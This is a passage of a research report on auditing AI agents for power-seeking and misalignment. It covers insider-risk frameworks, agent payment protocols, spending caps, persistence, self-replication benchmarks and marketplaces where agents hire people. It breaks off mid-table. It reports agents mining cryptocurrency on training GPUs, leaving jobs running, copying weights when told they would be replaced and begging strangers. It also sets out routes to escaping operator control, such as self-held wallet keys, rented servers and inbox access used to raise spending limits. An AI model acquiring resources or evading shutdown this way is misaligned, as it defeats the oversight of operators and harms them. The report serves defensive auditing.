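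They divide protective measures into those an organisation takes before it trusts someone, those it takes afterwards, and foundations such as governance and security culture. Most of the later measures and the foundations also apply to AI systems. An organisation can limit an AI system's access, monitor its activity, investigate anything suspicious and decommission the system as a sanction.

Employee vetting is hard to apply to an AI agent. An employer checks an applicant's identity, qualifications and criminal record, and may look for debts or contact with criminals, but none of these checks applies directly to a model. Martin and Mercer suggest substitutes, such as reading the developer's written description of the model (a kind of CV), examining its training data and testing its honesty. They see one advantage in vetting a model, since it never tires of tests and an organisation with enough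 resources might evaluate it in a day. But a model has no life outside work to check, and a scheming agent could behave well in a test, as a dishonest applicant can in an interview.

After vetting, an employer watches for warning signs, but these are uncertain even in people. Traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk, and practitioners still struggle to find reliable predictors. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer say that it is even harder to know what to look for in an AI system. In their 2025 paper *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, they add that there is limited evidence that many established practices work. An operator who borrows from personnel security therefore gets a sensible list of measures, but has little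 reason to be confident in any one of them.

Deterrence works on people by making them expect to be caught, but it hardly applies to AI agents. For AI, Martin and Mercer suggest convincing foreign states and criminals that any attempt to recruit or manipulate an AI system will fail. This might discourage someone from hijacking an agent, but it would not stop a misaligned agent, which acts without being recruited.

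Their list for human insiders includes exit procedures, the steps an employer takes when someone leaves, but their list for AI does not. They thought it less plausible that an AI system could keep causing harm after an organisation had removed it. That now looks too optimistic, because Shapira and colleagues' agents left cron jobs running. Operators need an exit procedure for agents that covers scheduled jobs, stored files and login keys as well as the agent itself.

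Pistillo and colleagues found that most American government definitions of insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the official programmes built on them may not cover AI systems. The US military has already put models on classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used its general AI platform. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and tightening controls as problems appear. They also want the government to define which behaviours should disqualify a model from access. Martin and Mercer say nobody has the warning signs this would require.

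An AI agent could leak, steal or sabotage, as a human insider could, but several defences against insiders depend on the insider being human. When Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human insiders pose, the phrase is therefore a reasonable description of the possible harm but a misleading guide to defence.

### The benign but fallible agent

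Most research on agent security does not consider misaligned agents. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) explicitly states the usual assumption that agents are "benign but fallible". Such agents try to do as they are told, but they make mistakes and attackers can mislead them.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. They recorded which adversary each system was designed to resist:

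- Ten assume a benign but fallible agent, which planted instructions or its own errors can lead astray.
- Six distrust tools made by third parties.
- Two distrust other outside sources of data.
- One distrusts the company that provides the agent.
- Six define no threat model.

The categories overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 21. According to Michael and Roesner, all but one of the systems assume that both the agent and its provider are benign, and the exception drops that assumption only for the provider. So none of the 21 is designed to contain an agent with aims of its own. Michael and Roesner call for a wider range of threat models, but the adversaries they suggest adding are malicious users and providers.

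A system designed for an honest agent may still stop a misaligned one. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules through ordinary code or by asking the user to decide, and these rules work the same way whatever the agent's motive. Systems that use a second AI model as the judge are less certain to stop a misaligned agent, because the judge's motives also matter.

The assumption has more effect on what designers leave out. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions did not start with this access, but old sessions kept it and users could reopen them. This is mostly untidy if the agent is honest, but an auditor who assumes that the agent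 wants to keep its access would list every old session that still has permissions.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also concentrates on attacks against agents deployed for benign purposes. It mentions only in passing that agents inside an organisation could be insider threats. The brief describes a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta", under which an agent is especially dangerous if it has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One proposal is never to allow all three together. This would still permit an agent that has private data and outside communication but reads only trusted company files, because an attacker would have nowhere to plant instructions. A misaligned agent with the same access could leak the data anyway, because it doesn't need planted instructions.

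Some researchers have noticed the omission. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent whose training gave it the wrong goals. It observes that catalogues organised by type of attack misclassify this threat because there is no attacker. It also claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because it defines the threat to include only agents that behave correctly when tested.

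Gekker and colleagues come closest to asking for the missing threat model. They based their agenda for the whole field on interviews and a workshop with experts in industry, government and civil society. Studying how AI might attack the infrastructure that hosts it ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important topics. The cost-effectiveness score divides a topic's importance by the effort it needs and by the number of existing projects, so neglected topics score higher. Even this topic mainly concerns an AI system acting "at the direction of an attacker", who could be a person or another AI system. Gekker and colleagues add in a note that the vast majority of the work would also help if a model attacked without direction.

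### Whether existing reviews already cover this

Security engineers may feel they have been asking this question for years. One reader told Shlegeris that the whole subject is "a decades-old problem", because companies have always had to trust their administrators. Another cited the maxim "assume breach", which means planning as though an intruder already has an employee's access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, but they acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

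The objection is right for many controls. Programs often inherit passwords and keys from the computer they run on, whether or not they need them. Goel ran a simple agent with five tools ten times with such secrets available and no safeguards, and it did something unsafe in every run. A reviewer worried about hijacking or a disloyal employee would remove the secrets. An auditor who assumes the agent is misaligned would also remove them, since a password is useful for almost any aim, and would learn nothing new from the exercise.

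The results differ when a control depends on people being independent of one another. Suppose a company requires one engineer to write a change and another to approve it. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies. If 10% were, there would still be roughly a 90% chance that a randomly chosen approver was honest, and roughly a 99% chance that at least one of two approvers was.

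Now suppose copies of one AI model do both jobs. A conventional review that assumes one compromised insider would still pass this arrangement, because the other party has to approve the change. Gekker and colleagues warn that it is weaker than it looks even if the agents are honest, since models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and fall for the same tricks. A reviewer concerned about hijacking could try to keep outside material away from the approving agent, but neither that nor adding more copies would help if the copies acquired the same aim in training. Gekker and colleagues recommend human review, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proof that the software cannot break a given rule.

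Copies of an agent might not cooperate. Two copies that each want to finish their own task may have no interest in each other's success, and could even compete for the same computer. The risk of cooperation is greatest if they share a long-term aim that either of them could advance. A conventional reviewer could allow for this by assuming that every agent in the company is compromised and working towards the same end, but that would be the same as auditing for a misaligned agent.

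## Money and payment systems

An agent that wants long-term power has no legal name, body or computers of its own. Money can make up for much of this, because the agent can use it to rent a server, pay a person to run an errand or pay another agent to cooperate. Money also keeps its value until the agent needs it, whereas a stolen password stops working once the owner changes it. Such an agent would therefore want money more than most other resources, provided that sellers will accept it from the agent. Many sellers check a buyer's identity, a practice known in finance as "know your customer", so an auditor has to examine both the account balance and whether sellers make these checks.

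Money matters less under the two narrower motives. A score-seeking agent might pay for an answer during the test but has no reason to save. An agent intent on finishing its task wants money only when it has to pay for something it needs, such as data behind a paywall.

### Why companies build payments for agents

Coinbase, a digital-currency exchange, points out that cards and API keys both need a person to set them up, by entering a card number or copying a key into a file. When the company launched wallets for agents, it complained that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Builders also want payments small enough to cover a single API request. Coinbase charges sellers a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand each month.

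Websites have their own reason to want bots to be able to pay. The internet services company Cloudflare reports in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* that sites on its network send bots more than a billion messages a day saying that they must pay. Most bots have no standard way to pay.

This is a reasonable argument, and giving an agent a wallet with $20 in it is safer than pasting a company card number into its instructions. But the steps that builders want to remove, such as opening an account and waiting for approval, would also slow down a misaligned agent.

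### A wallet the agent controls

x402 is an open standard for paying over the web. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which a web server can send in reply to a request. Buyers usually pay in USDC, a digital currency worth one US dollar, and the payment goes onto a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep. A wallet is a secret cryptographic key with a matching address that others can pay.

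Suppose an agent wants a report that a website sells for one cent:

1. The agent requests the report. The server replies with code 402, the price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
2. The agent's software signs an authorisation with the wallet's key. In an example from Avalanche, a blockchain network, the authorisation fixes the payer, the payee, the amount and a 65-second window in which it is valid.
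3. The agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server checks the signature or asks a facilitator to do so. A facilitator is a service that verifies payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. The money moves, usually in about a second, and the server sends the report.

Buyers can pay through x402 without saying who they are. The x402 documentation treats the wallet as the buyer's identity and says that AI agents can pay "without account creation or credential management". Anyone can trace the payment on the ledger, but they may find only an address with no name attached. Getting the first money is harder, since people mostly buy digital currency from exchanges that check their identity. An agent without an exchange account needs someone to fund its wallet, or it could sell something through x402, because a seller also needs only an address.

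Once a payment settles, nobody can reverse it, though the seller may send the money back. Coinbase's facilitator screens the payer and the recipient against US sanctions lists and other signs of risk, and can decline a payment before any money moves. But anyone can run a facilitator, so an agent that pays sellers who use a different one may never encounter this screening. Circle, which issues USDC, can also freeze the USDC held at an address.

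Who can cap the spending depends on who controls the key. If the agent holds the key outright, the only sure limit is the balance. Fireblocks, a company that stores digital currency for businesses, advises keeping that balance small. Coinbase also offers developers spending controls, which it calls a "client-side budget". These run in the buyer's own software, so they work only if the agent can't change that software or use the key outside it.

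Coinbase's ready-made wallet is stricter. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet MCP Tools*, only the owner can set limits, add funds or send money to an address of their choice, while the agent can pay only for x402 services. However, anyone can offer an x402 service, so this restricts how the agent pays more than whom it pays.

Circle also offers a wallet for agents, and confirms sign-ins and changes to spending limits by emailing a one-time code. Circle warns that an agent with access to the owner's inbox can sign in and "perform all wallet operations". The agent could presumably also confirm a higher spending limit for itself. An operator who approved the inbox and the wallet separately might never notice that access to the inbox gives the agent control of the wallet.

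### A signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, while the companies that handle the money receive a separate payment mandate.

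The user can approve the final basket in person or sign a set of conditions and leave. An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* concerns a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, and the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts mandates for one pair of that model, from one named merchant, for at most $200. They expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that ordinary software runs without an AI model, shows the user these terms. The user confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs. The mandates name the agent's key, so no other agent can use them.
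3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs the basket.
4. The agent signs final versions of both mandates, which tie them to that basket.
5. The user's payment provider checks the payment against the limits and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The agent passes the token to the merchant, whose software checks the goods against the checkout mandate.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment and the basket match, and both companies return signed receipts.

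In AP2, the user sets the spending cap and other companies' software enforces it. This matters because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* tells designers to treat all agents as potential attackers, on the grounds that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. By contrast, most of the permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed assume an honest agent. The AP2 documentation also mentions an "otherwise malicious" shopping agent, so the design covers an agent with aims of its own.

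In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the rule against spending one mandate on several purchases at once applies mainly to the agent's own software. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but are not required to. An auditor should therefore find out whether the AI model can reach the signing key directly or has to go through ordinary code that checks each purchase first. The protocol also lets one company play several or all of the roles, which leaves fewer independent checks.

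AP2's mandates and receipts serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 does not decide the outcome. Whether anyone can reverse a charge depends on the means of payment. Card issuers can reverse charges, but AP2 also works with x402, which makes payments irreversible. The agent relies on the identity check its user passed to get the card and passes none of its own.

### Purchases through connected accounts

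Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can buy things through accounts that their users already have. If a user asks Muse for a kettle, Muse picks one and the user approves the total in the chat. Muse then pays through Link, a payment service from Stripe. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the card or other payment method the user has saved in Link. For other shops, Link issues a virtual card that works only for that one purchase. Muse never receives the user's real payment details.

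Requiring the user to approve every total strongly limits what an agent can spend, as long as the user reads the requests. An auditor should check whether ordinary software writes those requests, as AP2 requires, or whether the model writes them and could word them misleadingly.

Meta also plans to let Muse use logins stored in 1Password, a password manager, according to The Paypers. These logins could be more useful to a power-seeking agent than the virtual card, because the user has already passed any identity check on those accounts and some shops keep a card on file. The auditor needs to know whether a purchase charged to one of those saved cards would still require approval through Link.

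OpenAI and Visa have agreed to build Visa's payment tools into OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that users would set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals, while Visa would handle fraud, chargebacks and refunds. The companies say that coding agents could eventually buy computing power the same way. By contrast, when ChatGPT gained links to users' bank accounts in May 2026, it could read balances and transactions but not move money (Quartz, 2026).

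The table compares the three designs, assuming that the AP2 purchase is by card.

| | x402 wallet | AP2 mandate | Muse with Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cap a payment? | Whoever controls the wallet's settings; if the agent holds the key, only the balance limits it | The user, in the mandate | The user, by approving each total |
| Who can trace it? | Anyone, but perhaps only to an address | The user, merchant and payment companies | The user, merchant and payment companies |
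| Who can reverse it? | Nobody, though the seller may refund it | The card issuer, after a dispute | The card issuer, after a dispute; Link also covers some returns and losses |
| Who can freeze the money? | The currency's issuer; some facilitators can decline a payment | The payment provider or card issuer | Stripe or the card issuer |
| Is there an identity check? | None to pay, usually one to buy the currency | The user has passed one | The user has passed one |

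A dollar in an x402 wallet is worth more to an agent seeking long-term power than a dollar of credit on its user's card, because the user can cancel the card. If the agent has kept a copy of the wallet's key, it can keep spending after the operator has closed all the agent's logins, unless the operator empties the wallet first.

### Limits on amount, goods and payee

A spending limit restricts how much an agent may pay, but not what it may buy or whom it may pay. Those need their own limits, though operators sometimes treat a spending limit as if it covered them. AP2 has separate settings for all three. Coinbase's developer page *SpendControls* lists optional limits on amounts, currencies, networks and payees, but none on what the agent buys.

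Suppose an operator wants an agent to buy printer paper for less than $50. If the operator sets only a spending limit, the agent could spend the money on server time instead. If the operator only restricts the agent to one large online shop, it could buy gift cards there and exchange them for other things. If the operator specifies only the paper, the agent could pay any price to any seller, including one that overcharges on purpose.

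Using all three limits leaves the agent little freedom, at least when it buys paper. AP2 checks goods by their product codes, and a code identifies a packet of paper well enough. Codes work less well for services, because a merchant cannot tell from the code for an hour of computing what the computer will run.

### Overspending by accident

An agent can waste money without any motive. Fortune (2026) reports that banks and retailers worry that agents will overspend or buy the wrong item, and that customers will then deny having authorised the purchase. Coinbase's documentation describes faults that could cause unintended spending. If an x402 payment is slow to settle and the software makes a new one instead of waiting, the buyer can pay twice. If a developer forgets to choose between test money and real money, the software uses real money.

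These worries and known faults do not show how often agents overspend. Shapira and colleagues' agents gave some evidence of the underlying habit when they left background processes running, which would have kept adding to the bill on a server that charged by the hour.

A spending cap works well against an agent's mistakes because it limits how much money the agent can lose. AP2's designers argue that enforced limits strictly bound the worst case when an agent chooses badly. This is true of the money spent under a mandate, but the limits do not restrict what an agent can do with its purchases.

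### Why a low cap does not bound the harm

An agent with $5 to spend could rent a phone number for a month and use it to open accounts on the many websites that accept anyone who can enter a code sent by text message. One account might include free computing time, and another might let the agent sell its work, so the agent could gain a place to run and a source of income without exceeding its spending limit. The same $5 spent on stock photographs would give it almost nothing, but a reviewer who looks only at the amount cannot tell the two purchases apart.

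Spending caps also add up across copies and sessions, which an operator may overlook when setting a per-session cap. Coinbase gives five cents per payment and $5 per session as example limits for its wallet. If an operator runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with its own wallet and these limits, the copies can spend a total of $5,000 by running one session each. If a job scheduler starts a new session for every copy each hour, they can spend $120,000 a day. In general, n copies that each run k sessions with a cap of c per session can spend n × k × c.

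To spend at that rate on one aim, the copies would need to cooperate and have funds in their wallets. But honest copies that share a fault could also spend that quickly. Base, a blockchain network that carries x402 payments, advises developers to cap total spending across all the programs they run. A single shared wallet with a fixed balance limits spending in much the same way, unless it is set to refill automatically.

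## Computing power and the ability to keep running

Money would be useful to a power-seeking agent largely for renting computers, because an agent can act only while a computer is running it. The program that runs the agent's loop needs only a very cheap server, but the model itself usually needs graphics processing units (GPUs), which cost far more. Most agents therefore send each step to a model running on its provider's computers and pay by the amount of text processed.

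### Three levels of persistence

Persistence is an agent's ability to keep running, or to start again, after its operator meant it to stop. Ordinary tools provide it at three levels.

| What persists | Ordinary tool that supplies it | How the operator ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A process that restarts | A job scheduler | Delete the schedule as well as closing the session |
| Notes or instructions that outlive a session | A to-do file or a saved disk image | Find the notes and delete them |
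| A copy on machines the operator does not control | An account with a cloud provider | Get the host, the model provider or whoever pays to cut it off |

Many personal agents now restart by design. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running such agents, became popular in early 2026 partly because of its "heartbeat", which wakes the agent at set intervals to look for work. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that every heartbeat costs money because it calls the model, so owners who leave an agent on overnight can get a surprisingly large bill. The bill is also useful because it shows owners that something is still running.

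Agents also commonly keep notes between sessions. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an agent model called ROME, describes a to-do file in which the agent keeps its plans and open issues from one session to the next. The training system can also stop a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent, and save its state for later use. Agents need tools like these to keep track of long projects, but the same file can also carry an aim that the operator never intended. The agent doesn't need a scheduler to resume pursuing that aim, because the operator restarts it by reopening the project. An auditor should therefore find out which files new sessions read automatically and whether the agent can write to them.

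An operator can delete a cron job in a minute. A copy of the agent on a server rented elsewhere is harder to remove, because the operator has to rely on other companies and may not know the server exists.

### Agents that are mostly text

An agent can copy itself without copying its model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, estimates that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes of text. Anyone can download the rest of the program. The weights, which are the numbers that training produces, take up about a terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters, 20 million times as much as the agent's files.

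In the essay's example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a hosting company. While she sleeps, it uses her login to rent a server and starts a second instance there with the same personality and instructions. This is harmless because Alice asked for it, but the same access would let the agent copy itself without being asked.

These copies are vulnerable because they need someone else's model for every step. The model provider can refuse their requests, the host can close the server, and payment companies can cut off the money. Defenders may also find security flaws in the program that runs the agents. None of these is certain to work, since an agent can switch to another provider or to a model whose weights are public. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are expensive to deal with but do not threaten civilisation. It rates the copying of model weights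 as a more serious danger.

If a copy of the agent still uses the operator's API key, the operator can stop it by cancelling the key, wherever the copy is running. This doesn't work if the agent can pay for a model from its own wallet.

### Breaking out and full escape

News reports often use "escape" for any agent that leaves its test environment. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four activities that people confuse: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Agents have already broken in and broken out, and Sourbut's main example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He calls full escape and infiltration "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

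Breaking into somebody else's system, or out of the environment meant to contain it, does not by itself let an agent keep running. If an agent in a test reaches the open internet, its model and the program that repeatedly calls it are normally still running on the developer's computers. The agent therefore stops when the developer ends the test, unless it has left behind something that can start again. An auditor can reserve the term "full escape" for an agent that keeps running where neither its operator nor its developer can stop it.

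An agent that infiltrates an organisation stays inside it and uses its trusted position for its own ends. It needs almost no infrastructure of its own, such as a cloud account, because people find it useful and keep running it. A search for suspicious servers would not find it, so the auditor also has to look at what the agent can do during its normal work.

Agents could also run without permission on a company's own computers. This would be a rogue deployment, which is any set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, inside or outside the company.

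### The Conway Automaton

In February 2026 a developer called Sigil Wen released an agent designed to do openly much of what an auditor would worry about. The project's public description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, presents it as an AI that can earn its own existence and copy itself "without needing a human". When it first starts, it creates a digital-currency wallet and starts following an opening instruction from its creator. It must then earn enough to pay for its server and its model. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and at zero it stops. If it does well, it may rent another server, fund a new wallet, write an opening instruction for a "child" and leave the child to run independently.

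The agents run on Conway Cloud, which sells server time and access to models from several leading companies. Bankless reports that the service takes payment in digital currency and requires no account, identity check or human registration, but that nobody has verified whether it works on any meaningful scale.

Most of the features match something on the list of wants:

| Want | What the Automaton has | What limits it |
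|---|---|---|
| Money | Its own wallet and the means to sell work | It has to find customers |
| Computing power | Servers and models that it can rent by itself | The cloud's owner can turn them off |
| Continued operation | Scheduled checks while it sleeps, cheaper models when money is short, and copies | It stops when the balance reaches zero |
| Better reasoning and technology | A choice of leading models, new tools and the ability to edit its own code | Limits on how fast it can change itself |
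| Keeping its present aims | A file in which it describes its own identity | It cannot edit its basic laws |
| Freedom from correction | No need for a human operator | Its creator may audit every change |

The provisions for correcting the agent are weak. A right to audit changes does not let anyone stop the agent. Its three basic laws require it never to harm anyone, to live only from honest work, and never to deceive. It should accept "death" rather than break the first. Software prevents the agent from rewriting the file that contains these laws, but does not make the agent obey them. The same document describes an agent that is nearly out of money as "seeking any path to revenue", which fits awkwardly with the rule about honest work.

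Copying makes the problem worse. A parent agent writes its child's instructions, so the instructions can change a little with each copy, and the agents that earn the most, whether through honest work or fraud, can pay for the most copies. *Personality self-replicators* warns that this kind of selection favours whatever helps agents spread.

An auditor normally has to assume the agent's motive, but here the builder has supplied one by making it the agent's job to stay funded and keep running. An Automaton that follows its instructions perfectly will want money and computing power with no natural stopping point, just as a power-seeking agent would.

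The claim that it needs no human is exaggerated, though. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, Wen said that thousands of the agents were running, that he was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used these up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. If so, the agents were running largely on his money, and he could have stopped many of them by ceasing to pay. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* adds that an agent with a wallet still depends on the companies that train and host its model.

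For other operators, a service like Conway Cloud matters more than the Automaton itself. If operators give an agent an x402 wallet and open internet access, they also give it access to anything such a service sells. The agent can then get a server, even though the operator's list of tools doesn't include one.

#### Wen's reasons and Buterin's objection

Wen argues that models are already intelligent enough to do much more than they do, but are held back by a lack of autonomy. Someone still has to log in, hand over a key or approve a payment whenever an AI system needs a server or a web address. He expects agents to outnumber people eventually as models become cheaper to run. Because computing power is limited and costs money, he thinks any agent that lasts will have to earn enough to pay for it. On safety, he argues that developing such agents in public lets people watch how they evolve,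 while others might build them in secret.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied within days of the release. In a post quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he wrote that lengthening the "feedback distance between humans and AIs" was bad for the world, meaning the distance between an AI system's actions and the people who might judge and correct them. He thought that for now this would produce "slop" that solves nobody's problems. As AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, it would raise the risk of an outcome that people could not reverse.

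Buterin's objection holds even if the market works as Wen hopes. Wen could answer that customers provide feedback, since an agent that nobody pays soon stops running, but customers judge only what they buy and may never learn how the agent spends the money. Payment is also a poor sign that an agent has done something useful, because the victims of a scam pay too.

Wen's point about openness is better. People can read the Automaton's code and argue about it, as Buterin did. But the code can be public without anyone running agents with real money on the open internet. Bankless suggests testing the design in controlled settings, which would provide most of the same information with less risk.

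By September 2026 other people's agents were looking for money in public. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes an agent that claimed to be 12 days old and emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asking for freelance work to pay for its use of a model. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on agents that begged strangers for $20 and said they would be shut down without it. Some pretended to be children. It is unclear how much of this the agents' owners had asked for, but these messages show that an agent short of money can appeal to strangers' sympathy, which an audit limited to payment tools would miss.

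### Mining cryptocurrency during training

An agent that has computing power but no money may be able to use that power to get money. *Let It Flow* reports that early one morning, the firewall at Alibaba Cloud, a hosting company, flagged a burst of security violations from the servers on which researchers were training ROME. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept coming back in different training runs. When they checked the times against their own logs, they found that the violations matched moments when the agent was using tools and running code.

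The agent had made unauthorised network connections. It had also used some of the GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, that is, to do calculations that earn new coins on a blockchain. Its tasks did not include mining or require it. The mining took computing power away from the training, raised the team's costs and exposed the team to legal trouble.

The paper calls this behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries many actions and the successful ones become more likely. Mining looks like the pursuit of resources that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and it is one of the clearest examples of an agent taking computing power without being asked to. But it is weak evidence of a long-term aim, because the paper does not establish that the agent could have spent the coins or had a plan for them. Mining code is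 common online, so an agent trying many actions might run some without any further purpose.

The case tells us more about GPUs than about the agent's motives. Nobody had given the agent a payment method, so a spending cap would have changed nothing. But it had powerful chips, the freedom to run code and a network connection, and cryptocurrency mining needs little else. An auditor who assumes an agent wants power should therefore treat GPU time as a form of money, and check whether anyone compares how much an agent uses with how much its task needs. The researchers learned of the problem from the firewall, and their measurements of training progress had shown no sign of it.

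### Measuring self-replication

For several years, researchers have studied whether AI systems could spread by themselves. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described "rogue replication" as a separate threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues. The tests measure whether an agent can get resources, obtain a model's weights, install the model on new computers and persist there. They also cover agents that copy only their text and keep using a provider's model.

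In 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This measure is generous, because a task that a model completes in 7% of independent attempts would pass. RepliBench also tested each step separately, so a model that did well might still be unable to do all the steps in order.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the evidence on systems available up to mid-2025. They rated autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the level of risk. They add that the most realistic experiments may never be possible, since no responsible researcher would release a self-copying agent as a test.

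Newer models do much better. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model that anyone can download. The table gives their success rates with and without the runs where they refused the task.

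| Model | Released | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Smaller models could copy themselves in full. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. In a separate trial, the researchers gave it one instruction and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a second machine, that copy made a second copy, and the second copy made a third. The chain spanned three continents and took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

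These rates come from easy conditions, in which each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and the agents were following orders. Chains of copies also tend to fail. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, so its chance of making all three without a retry was about one in a thousand. For a population to grow, each copy must produce more than one successor on average, and at a 6% success rate each copy would need at least 17 attempts. An agent with time and many weak targets could make that many, but someone might notice the failed attempts.

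While these results improved, companies relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from its safeguard thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a release.

The newest measurements concern cheap household devices and come from Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Anthropic, October 2026). A model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps needed for replication but make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep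 improving at their past rate. A population of models on household devices might take days to double, but it would be hard to shut down because no single company could turn it off.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives more figures from the study. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices, but these had no password protection, so the result is an upper limit. The researchers also ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-token reply would take more than 20 minutes. Weaker hardware can run only weaker models. Saxton put a model with a billion parameters on a small home computer and gave it three devices to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

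All these studies measure what models can do when told to copy themselves. There is less evidence about whether they would do so unasked, but Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies on this question. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told that they would be replaced. Boxuan Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they controlled a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service working.

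Such pressure makes an agent's motive hard to identify. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services that an agent has deployed. An agent that makes copies in this test might be trying to survive or doing its job of keeping the service available. One way to tell would be to end the job and see whether the agent shuts the copies down.

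## Reaching the physical world through hired people and machines

An AI agent has no body, so it needs people or machines to carry out physical acts. Physical reach is its ability to cause such acts, such as getting a parcel delivered or moving a robot arm. An agent can gain physical reach by hiring people, operating connected machines such as robots and automated laboratories, or persuading staff who already work for its operator.

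A power-seeking agent could use hired people and machines to get things that software cannot supply, such as a computer plugged in at an address the agent's operator doesn't know about. An agent intent on finishing its task wants this kind of help only when the obstacle is physical, and a score-seeking agent rarely finds it useful.

### A marketplace where agents hire people

In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. Agents connect through an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to tools. By December the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles.

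Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the site's public listings on 20 February 2026 and got 303 tasks, all posted since 5 February. Based on account identifiers, 99 listings (32.7%) came through programmatic channels (the API or MCP) and 204 through the website.

Both researchers independently read every listing and marked whether it was relevant to security. They then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse.

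| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | Example |
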